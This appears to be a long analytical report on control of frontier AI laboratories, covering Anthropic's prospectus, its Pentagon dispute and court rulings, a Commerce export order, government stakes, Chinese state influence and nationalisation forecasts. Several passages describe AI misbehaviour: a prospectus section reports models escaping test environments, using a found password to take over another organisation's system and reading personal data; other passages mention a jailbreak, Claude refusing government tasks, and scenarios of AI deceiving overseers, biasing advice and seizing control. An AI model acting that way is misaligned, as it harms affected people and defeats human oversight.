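Anthropic's prospectus reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which rose in value as the company did. Its operating loss was only $693 million. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and none supplied more than 10%. Investors could use these figures to judge whether Anthropic could afford to postpone a model.

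The prospectus also contained safety information that Anthropic might not otherwise have published. According to NDTV, four models escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model found a stored password while attempting an impossible task and used it to take control of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic had announced similar break-ins over the summer, so some of this may have been new detail about known incidents.

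Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, but said it had notified everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

Readers disagreed about how candid the rest of the document was. Anthropic spent more than 90 pages on risks, including the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the Los Angeles Times called its effort to warn investors remarkable. Thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Both reactions are reasonable, because the document warns of catastrophe but mostly in the cautious legal language that companies use for ordinary business risks.

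A prospectus is also written for investors, who mainly need to know what could affect the value of their shares. If Anthropic found the hospital danger in an unreleased model and fixed it cheaply, the company might never have to mention the danger in a filing. If the fix delayed a major product, investors would probably hear about the delay, but hospitals might still not learn which systems were vulnerable.

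OpenAI's draft prospectus may answer some of the same questions about its finances and safety incidents. The SEC has had a copy since June, but the public will not see it unless OpenAI goes ahead with a listing.

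## What power do governments hold over the laboratories?

Governments can influence an AI company even without owning its shares or choosing its directors. They have five main powers: they can buy the company's products or refuse to, forbid it to sell them, investigate it, compel it to work for them, and own part of it. The US government used or threatened to use all five in 2025 and 2026.

| Power | Main legal basis | Case |
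|---|---|---|
| Buying | Procurement law | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic (2026) |
| Forbidding | Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models (2026) |
| Investigating | Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC opens an inquiry into the laboratories (2026) |
| Compelling | Defense Production Act | The Pentagon threatens to use the act against Anthropic (2026) |
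| Owning | Subsidy and foreign-investment law | The government takes shares in Intel and US Steel (2025) |

Threatening to stop buying from a company gives a government more leverage when it can find another supplier, and Anthropic was easier to replace than SpaceX. In June 2025 Donald Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts after the two men fell out. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

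### The terms Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

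Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had refused: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The argument was therefore largely about who should decide what the Pentagon's AI tools could safely do. The Pentagon thought it should decide, not a private company. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for either use and wanted the contract to rule them out.

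The Pentagon argues that an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, while Anthropic's founders answer to almost nobody outside the company. It also argues that commanders need to know a tool will work as instructed during an operation. But the range of lawful uses is wide. Dario Amodei argued that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

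In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which presidents have required companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Hegseth did not invoke the act, so no court has decided whether it could force a company to remove a model's restrictions.

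On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic says in its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that the Pentagon had previously agreed to the same two conditions.

### Two designations and two courts

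Officials normally reserve the supply-chain label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
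| First ruling | Suspended the designation in March | Refused to suspend it in April |
| Main ruling | Struck it down in August | Upheld it in September, by two votes to one |

The government's lawyers described a much narrower ban in court than Hegseth had announced. They told Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said a contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade that.

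Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public statements. She called the evidence officials offered for their actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. They refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

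In their September ruling, the judges considered the wording of the statute, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this required malicious intent. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

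The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

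That reasoning could apply to almost any software company, because most of them update their products and limit how customers may use them. Anthropic made this argument on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

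The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

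### The order that took two models offline

The Commerce Department used a much faster power in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

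Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards that blocked most of its hacking abilities. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak.

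Amazon's researchers reportedly found the technique and told the White House about it (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Some reports said the researchers told Anthropic first. If these accounts are right, a non-voting investor helped take Anthropic's best models off the market. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so it may have had a commercial motive as well as a security one.

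The legal basis for the order was weak. Under export law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. It has often done this to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with using the same power against a chatbot:

- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted users from every foreign country.
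- Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could respond that a foreign company might train a copy of the model on thousands of its answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can also work backwards from the program to its source code.

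A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew it a week later, 18 days after the letter arrived. Officials had already restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

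When access returned, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release and to assign its own researchers to the work (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system for the government and AI companies to cooperate on releases (Mayer Brown, 2026). Anthropic's promises were also voluntary, but it made them after seeing how quickly officials could turn off its main product.

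A similar order could hold back the hospital-breaking model within hours. However, an export control restricts only foreigners' access, so if Anthropic found a reliable way to check nationality, it could obey the order and still sell the model to American criminals. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### How far can a company refuse?

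Anthropic kept both of its restrictions. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A laboratory that got half its revenue from the military would have found it much harder to refuse. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, but no court has tested that figure.

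The refusal gave Anthropic little control over what the military did with AI. OpenAI took a military contract, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reported. A company can keep its product out of a weapon, but the weapon may still be built if a rival sells a similar model.

Anthropic also had much less freedom to refuse an order than a request. It had resisted requests to withdraw Fable, but it complied with the June letter the same evening despite disagreeing with it. A lawsuit might have succeeded because the order's legal basis was weak, but Anthropic's executives would have risked prosecution if they had kept the models running in the meantime.

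The government might also want to use a dangerous model. Suppose the Pentagon wanted the model that could break hospital systems for attacks on an enemy's networks, and Anthropic's testers objected. If Anthropic refused to supply it, the Pentagon could exclude the company from other contracts or threaten again to use the Defense Production Act. Neither the trust nor the founders' majority would protect Anthropic from that pressure.

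### Washington as a shareholder

The US government can also gain influence by owning part of a company. In August 2025 it took a stake of just under 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) puts the government's payment at $11.1 billion, while Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* puts it at nearly $9 billion. The larger figure includes $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received. The rest came mostly from grants the government had promised but not yet paid.

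The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't let officials veto a sale.

The US government holds a golden share in US Steel, which gives it a veto over certain decisions but no economic stake. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the government's consent to cut promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer jobs abroad or, in many cases, close a plant. Trump exercises these rights himself while he is president.

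In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but the administration got the company to drop the plan by threatening to use the veto that comes with its golden share.

| | Intel | US Steel | OpenAI (reported talks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic stake | Just under 10% | None | 5% |
| Ordinary votes | Yes, mostly cast with the board | None | Not settled |
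| Board seats | None | One director | Not settled |
| Vetoes | None | Investment, jobs, location and some closures | Not settled |

The US government may take a stake in OpenAI next. In June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed taking shares in AI companies, and CNBC confirmed that the administration was talking to OpenAI. Sam Altman had reportedly proposed the idea in 2025. Trump said publicly that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American people and that his team would look into it. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

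A July report said OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Neither side has announced a deal, and it is unclear who would supply the shares or whether they would carry votes.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion. It would give the government little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. But it could make the government a worse regulator. If officials ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the stake would lose more than $6 billion. Officials might also favour OpenAI over its competitors, or rescue it with public money if it failed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns.

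A stake like the one in Intel would not let the government stop the hospital-breaking model, but a golden share could if its terms covered product releases. The Granite City case shows that officials can also use a veto to keep something running. With a similar veto at a laboratory, they might prevent the company from withdrawing a model the military relied on, even if the company had found it dangerous.

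### Investigators in Washington and regulators in Brussels

An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun weeks earlier. The FTC can demand documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices. It can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting wrongdoing. It used this power in September 2025 to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how their chatbots affected children.

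The FTC cannot ban a model just because it is dangerous. It would have to show, for example, that a laboratory had called a model safe when its own tests showed otherwise. But an investigation can help even without a penalty, because it lets officials read the testers' reports. State attorneys general can also investigate laboratories, as they did before OpenAI's restructuring.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce against their developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also request information from a developer, test the model itself and then require the developer to reduce a serious risk. A company that ignores these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its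 worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion.

A laboratory could treat a fine of that size as a business expense, but losing the European market would do it more harm. The Commission must follow published rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, so the process is much closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than the Commerce Department's letter was. It is also slower, and its reach is limited. If the Commission kept the hospital-breaking model out of Europe, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Paris.

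### How the Chinese state influences its developers

The Chinese state can influence a developer in several ways before any dispute becomes public. Since August 2023, under rules that work much like a licence, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, developers are expected to test their models on questions the models should refuse, including politically forbidden ones, and to ensure that the models refuse at least 95% of them.

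State funds also provide money. In March 2025 alone, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. That January, the central government helped set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. A city that invests in a developer may expect it to open an office there and hire local staff, and a developer that hopes for more money has a reason to agree.

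The Chinese state also uses "special management shares", a form of golden share. It usually takes a stake of about 1% in an important subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and chose one of the subsidiary's three directors. The fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both companies build leading AI models, but the shares were mainly a way to influence news and video, so they are weaker evidence of control over AI research.

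Chinese officials can also give a laboratory instructions without owning shares in it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek, a privately owned laboratory, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the resulting technical problems delayed the model. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

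A company that lists in Hong Kong remains subject to all these controls. Alibaba has been listed there since 2019, and Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax followed in January 2026. Mainland companies must file their plans with China's securities regulator before listing in Hong Kong or abroad, and the authorities can stop a listing on national security grounds. New shareholders who dislike the state's influence can sell their shares, but they cannot make a developer ignore its licence conditions.

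Chinese companies seldom refuse the state as openly as Anthropic did. They may usually comply, or they may settle disagreements in private. A public lawsuit like Anthropic's would be far riskier in China, where the courts answer to the ruling party.

### Does a listing make a company easier to press?

A company may be most vulnerable to government pressure just before it lists. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's $34 billion offering two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Anthropic was also preparing to list when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and Fortune's Bove wrote that open hostility with the administration could hinder the listing. That gave the company another reason to make its promises in June.

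Investors bought a record amount of stock when Anthropic went public in November, even though the Pentagon still called it a security risk. The money it raised makes it less dependent on government contracts. The listing does nothing to reassure foreign customers who might worry that Washington could cut off their access.

Once a company is listed, officials can also harm it by driving down its share price. On Anthropic's second day of trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. There is no good evidence that he moved the price, since other AI companies' shares fell that day too. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, still objected to the timing, saying "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC," and complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages.

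Bannon's complaint suggests that hurting a listed company can embarrass the government too. Few voters own Anthropic shares directly, but many own Amazon shares through pension and index funds. Because of Amazon's large stake, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would take about 1.4% off Amazon's market value. Voters' exposure to Anthropic will grow as insiders sell their shares and index funds buy them.

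Disclosure rules make it harder for governments to pressure a listed company in secret. If the company loses its main product because of a government order, it will usually have to tell investors, even if officials want the order kept secret. Anthropic announced the June order within hours while it was still a private company, but another private company might have kept quiet to avoid a fight. Regular filings also help officials by showing which suppliers and customers a company depends on most.

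A listing probably makes a large laboratory harder for an American government to shut down, especially once millions of voters own its shares. This would protect the company from officials who wanted to punish it for its opinions. It could also make officials slower to act against the hospital-breaking model if stopping its release might wipe $100 billion off the stock market just before an election.

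## What do forecasts say about who will hold control in ten years?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how much control founders, employees, investors and governments will each have in 2036. The closest are a survey about political influence in 2035 and some estimates of how likely the state is to intervene. The US government had not taken over a leading laboratory by December 2026, and forecasters disagree about whether it will.

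### A survey about 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 how AI would affect world power by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by CFR researchers Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to estimate how concentrated the ability to build frontier models would be and how far countries would agree on rules for AI. CFR then asked which events might change their answers, along with a set of policy questions.

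Nearly 70% of CFR's respondents expected frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate actor. This was one of the policy questions, so the figure probably rests on about 240 answers. CFR left governments out of the comparison, so a respondent could choose the laboratories while still expecting Washington to control them. The result also doesn't show who inside a laboratory would use the leverage. At SpaceX it would probably be Musk, but at OpenAI it could be Altman, the Foundation's directors or the staff.

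Respondents were split over how many organisations would be able to build frontier models. About 46% expected only two or three, while 54% expected dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% placed their answer near the middle of the scale. Younger respondents were more likely to expect only two or three (61% of those aged 35 to 49, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over). If dozens of organisations can build frontier models in 2035, who controls SpaceX or Anthropic will matter much less.

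CFR recruited respondents by emailing its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes, and does not present them as a representative sample. Among those who gave details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. About 73% considered themselves knowledgeable about international relations, but only 39% about AI. The survey is good evidence of what people close to American foreign policy expect, and their expectations may influence what governments do. It is weaker evidence of what will happen, and the respondents said they were unsure.

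More than 60% of the people CFR asked thought that nationalising a frontier laboratory would concentrate the ability to build frontier models. CFR did not ask how likely nationalisation was.

### How likely is a government takeover?

Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for questions such as *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy.

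| Event | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The US government takes control of an American AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | Metaculus, 82 people, November 2025 |
| The group that builds the first AGI belongs to a nationalised organisation | 12% | Metaculus, 69 people, December 2024 |
| The US nationalises a top laboratory by 2030 | 42% | Manifold, January 2025 |
| The US or Britain nationalises a frontier laboratory by 2035 | 44% | Manifold, January 2025 |
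| A US government project builds the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster | 34% | Workshop of 11 people, about 2025 |

These numbers are hard to compare because they are for different events. The government could take control of a small AI company, for example, without nationalising a top laboratory or building AGI.

The forecasts also cover different periods. If the risk of a takeover were the same every year, a 20% chance by the end of 2028 would mean about 7% a year, and roughly even odds over the ten years to 2036. But the risk may not be constant. On Manifold, adding five years and a second country raised the probability by only two percentage points. Perhaps traders thought a government would act soon or not at all. They may also have left the two prices inconsistent because they were betting only play money.

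Some forecasts come from too few people to be worth much. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 40% chance of "hard nationalization" for at least one frontier company when only two forecasters had answered.

The workshop used the most careful method. Participants made private estimates, read each other's reasons, looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements and made final estimates. They were forecasting who would lead the project to build an AI system that makes a leading team's research on algorithms ten times faster. If an American organisation built one first, and did so by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that the US government would lead the project. The government counted as leading if it decided when to start and stop training the model and received a copy to use as it chose.

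Participants gave a 14% chance that the government would bring several laboratories into one project and a 9% chance that it would hire a single company. They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and to nationalising a company partway through, and 3% to legally forcing a company to build the system. If the government did lead the project, they put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46%, which makes the overall chance about 16%.

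The remaining 66% includes futures in which founders might not stay in charge, because the government regulates laboratories strictly or takes over a model once a company has finished it. Three participants thought officials would be more likely to act at that stage, when they could see what the model could do.

The historical data suggested a figure higher than 34%. The US government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the data and 57% of the technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally gave an estimate of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the data, but their final answers still followed their initial ones closely. They remained very uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals that ran from 11% to 61% on average.

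### Bets on government stakes

On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 64 cents implies a probability of about 64%. In June 2026, the implied chance that the US government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman had all shown interest in some form of public ownership.

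Traders considered a US government stake in Anthropic much less likely. Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* reports that by May the odds had fallen from 26% to 16%, even though the company was cooperating more with the government. In July Anthropic had still not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

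The June price now looks too high. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed that it and its main American competitors each give 5% of their shares to a public fund, but that a deal might need an act of Congress. Trump replied "I might" when TIME asked him in an autumn interview whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal by early December. The lack of a deal would not prove the traders wrong, since an event with a 64% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. But the price moved 46 points in three days, which makes it a poor guide to the next ten years.

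These forecasts do not cover OpenAI's listing or the departure of any founder. OpenAI's leaders have given only loose guidance on the listing since Altman ruled out 2026. In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I think so" when asked whether it would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). OpenAI could be ready by then and still choose to wait.

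### How the state could take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI far more capable than people would matter too much to national security for private companies to build it alone. He expected laboratories to join the project more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. Officials would then make the decisions that founders make now, whatever the companies' share structures.

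His deadline has not passed, but so far the government has focused on controlling releases. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. That month the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. None of these measures let officials decide when a company trained a model or gave them ownership of one. In September the companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, which also falls far short of a joint project.

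*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has a similar starting point. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In the scenario, AI begins to automate AI research in 2027, and progress becomes so fast that the government enters a close partnership with the leading American developer. A joint committee of company leaders and officials makes the most important decisions, so the company's executives keep some control, while ordinary shareholders and most staff lose whatever influence they had. In one of the two endings, the AI systems deceive the committee and take control from humans.

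The main objection to both predictions is that governments move slowly. Four workshop participants thought that if such powerful AI arrived within a few years, officials would not have time to set up their own project. Four also expected the government to prefer supporting private companies, because it favors free markets or lacks technical staff.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) described a route to state ownership that does not depend on rapid AI progress. They argued that the companies might never make a lasting profit, because models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandoned the companies, the government could take them over and run them for the public. One reader replied that somebody would buy the companies' assets without a government rescue.

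That was a proposal rather than a prediction. Anthropic's record listing and OpenAI's higher valuation have made its condition harder to meet since August, though investors could still lose patience later in the decade.

### How a company could take control of its overseers

*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which the US government sets up a joint AI project but gradually loses control of it. In 2029 a fictional company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Because it fears China, the government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

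By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, but he drops the idea when the council's AI models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse. Apex's systems have been secretly favouring the company, and the less advanced models available to outsiders cannot detect the bias. By 2035 executives at the two companies make almost all the important decisions, even though they never win a majority on the council.

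Suppose the council had to decide whether to release the model that can break into hospital networks. Its members could legally say no, but if the only test results they could understand came from Apex's own AI, they would have to trust the company they were supposed to oversee.

80,000 Hours thinks power could become this concentrated in several ways, which might reinforce each other. A small group could use AI-controlled weapons to seize a government. A company could become so rich that governments depended on it for revenue and no longer needed their citizens' work. People might also lose the ability to understand what was happening because the AI systems advising them were biased.

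The scenario is deliberately extreme. In it, the American economy triples by 2035, which would require growth of about 20% a year if the boom began in 2029. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may never become that powerful, or that competitors may catch up quickly. Voters, courts, journalists and rival companies would also have reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours also warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

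### Do the listings entrench the founders?

Gill Whitehead, a former British online-safety regulator, argued in The Economist in May 2026 that the main danger was control by founders (*The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*). She pointed out that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had all written their own governance rules. She thought these departed from the usual safeguards against one person gaining unchecked control, such as an effective board and a succession plan.

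SpaceX's listing supports her argument. It raised $85.7 billion, according to Mint, while Musk's voting power fell by less than three percentage points. In *Tech oligarchs hack the firm, gain near total authority*, Slobodian (2026) similarly argued that founders had learned to take the public's money without accepting its oversight.

Anthropic strengthened its founders' position even more by creating the Class F share before going public, though no single founder controls that share. OpenAI fits the argument least because Altman cannot choose its directors.

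The columnist Matt Levine was more sympathetic to the founders' motives. He wrote that all technology founders like control, but AI founders also believe they are building something uniquely dangerous and do not want outside investors to control it. *AI Builds Some Pyramids* (Levine, 2026) quotes Musk as saying he would not feel comfortable building "a robot army" if shareholders could then remove him. This explains why founders want the votes, but it does not show that the technology is safer under their control.

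Others expect a listing to make founders more accountable. Cousins argues that it will bring closer scrutiny of how AI harms and benefits society. The disclosure of break-ins in Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence for this, although investors who dislike what they read can do little except sell.

Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, expects founders to share control with early investors and large technology companies. Amazon and Google would have to rely on their contracts to share control of Anthropic.

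Whitehead's argument is strongest over the next ten years, because the founders are still fairly young. At the end of 2036, Musk will be 65, Page and Brin 63, and Zuckerberg 52. Anthropic's special share lasts as long as at least three eligible founders remain. If nobody intervenes, most of today's founders could still control their companies in 2036, although they may have sold much of their stock.

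### Events that could move control

The table lists events that could change who controls the laboratories between 2026 and 2036. The last column is an inference from the companies' voting rules and contracts, not a published forecast.

| When | Event | Who would probably gain (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 May 2027 | Anthropic's lock-up ends for most holders | Employees, who could better afford to resign |
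| June 2027 | Musk's lock-up at SpaceX ends | Musk, who could sell many shares and still choose most directors |
| By 18 November 2027 | The lock-up ends for Anthropic's founders and largest holders | Outside investors, who would gain some votes but not a majority |
| 2027 or later | OpenAI lists | Outside investors, if public shares carry votes on removing directors; employees, who could sell more easily |
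| Any time | The US government takes small stakes in laboratories | The government, though it would gain more influence than formal control |
| Any time | The US government takes golden shares | The government, which could veto releases or withdrawals if the terms allowed it |
| 2027 in *AI 2027*, 2029 in the Apex scenario, or later | AI automates most AI research | Founders, executives and suppliers of computing power, at the expense of staff |
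| 2032 | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology ends | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's managers |
| Unknown | Fewer than three eligible founders remain at Anthropic | Public shareholders and the trust |
| Unknown | Musk, Zuckerberg, Page or Brin dies | An heir at Meta, and possibly at SpaceX; other shareholders at Alphabet once both founders have died |
| Unknown | A laboratory runs out of money | Its lenders and suppliers, or the government if it rescues the company |

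The lock-ups have the firmest dates but would probably change control the least. They could still affect the share price. The market strategist Michael Kramer pointed to Cerebras, whose shares fell in late September as its lock-up ended, according to Financial Express. A similar fall at Anthropic would make its employees poorer but would not change any votes in Founder LLC.

The order of events could matter as much as which events happen. If OpenAI goes public while its researchers are still hard to replace, they could threaten to leave unless the new charter protects the safety committee. If AI has already taken over most of their work by then, investors and managers could ignore that threat. A government that bought a stake before OpenAI went public could ask for a veto as part of the deal. If it bought the stake later, OpenAI might have to persuade public shareholders to accept the veto.

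### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasters disagree most about how fast AI will improve. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that someone would announce a "weakly general" AI system in June 2028, with a likely range from November 2026 to March 2032. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. Rewording the question to ask about automating every occupation moved the date to 2116, 69 years later.

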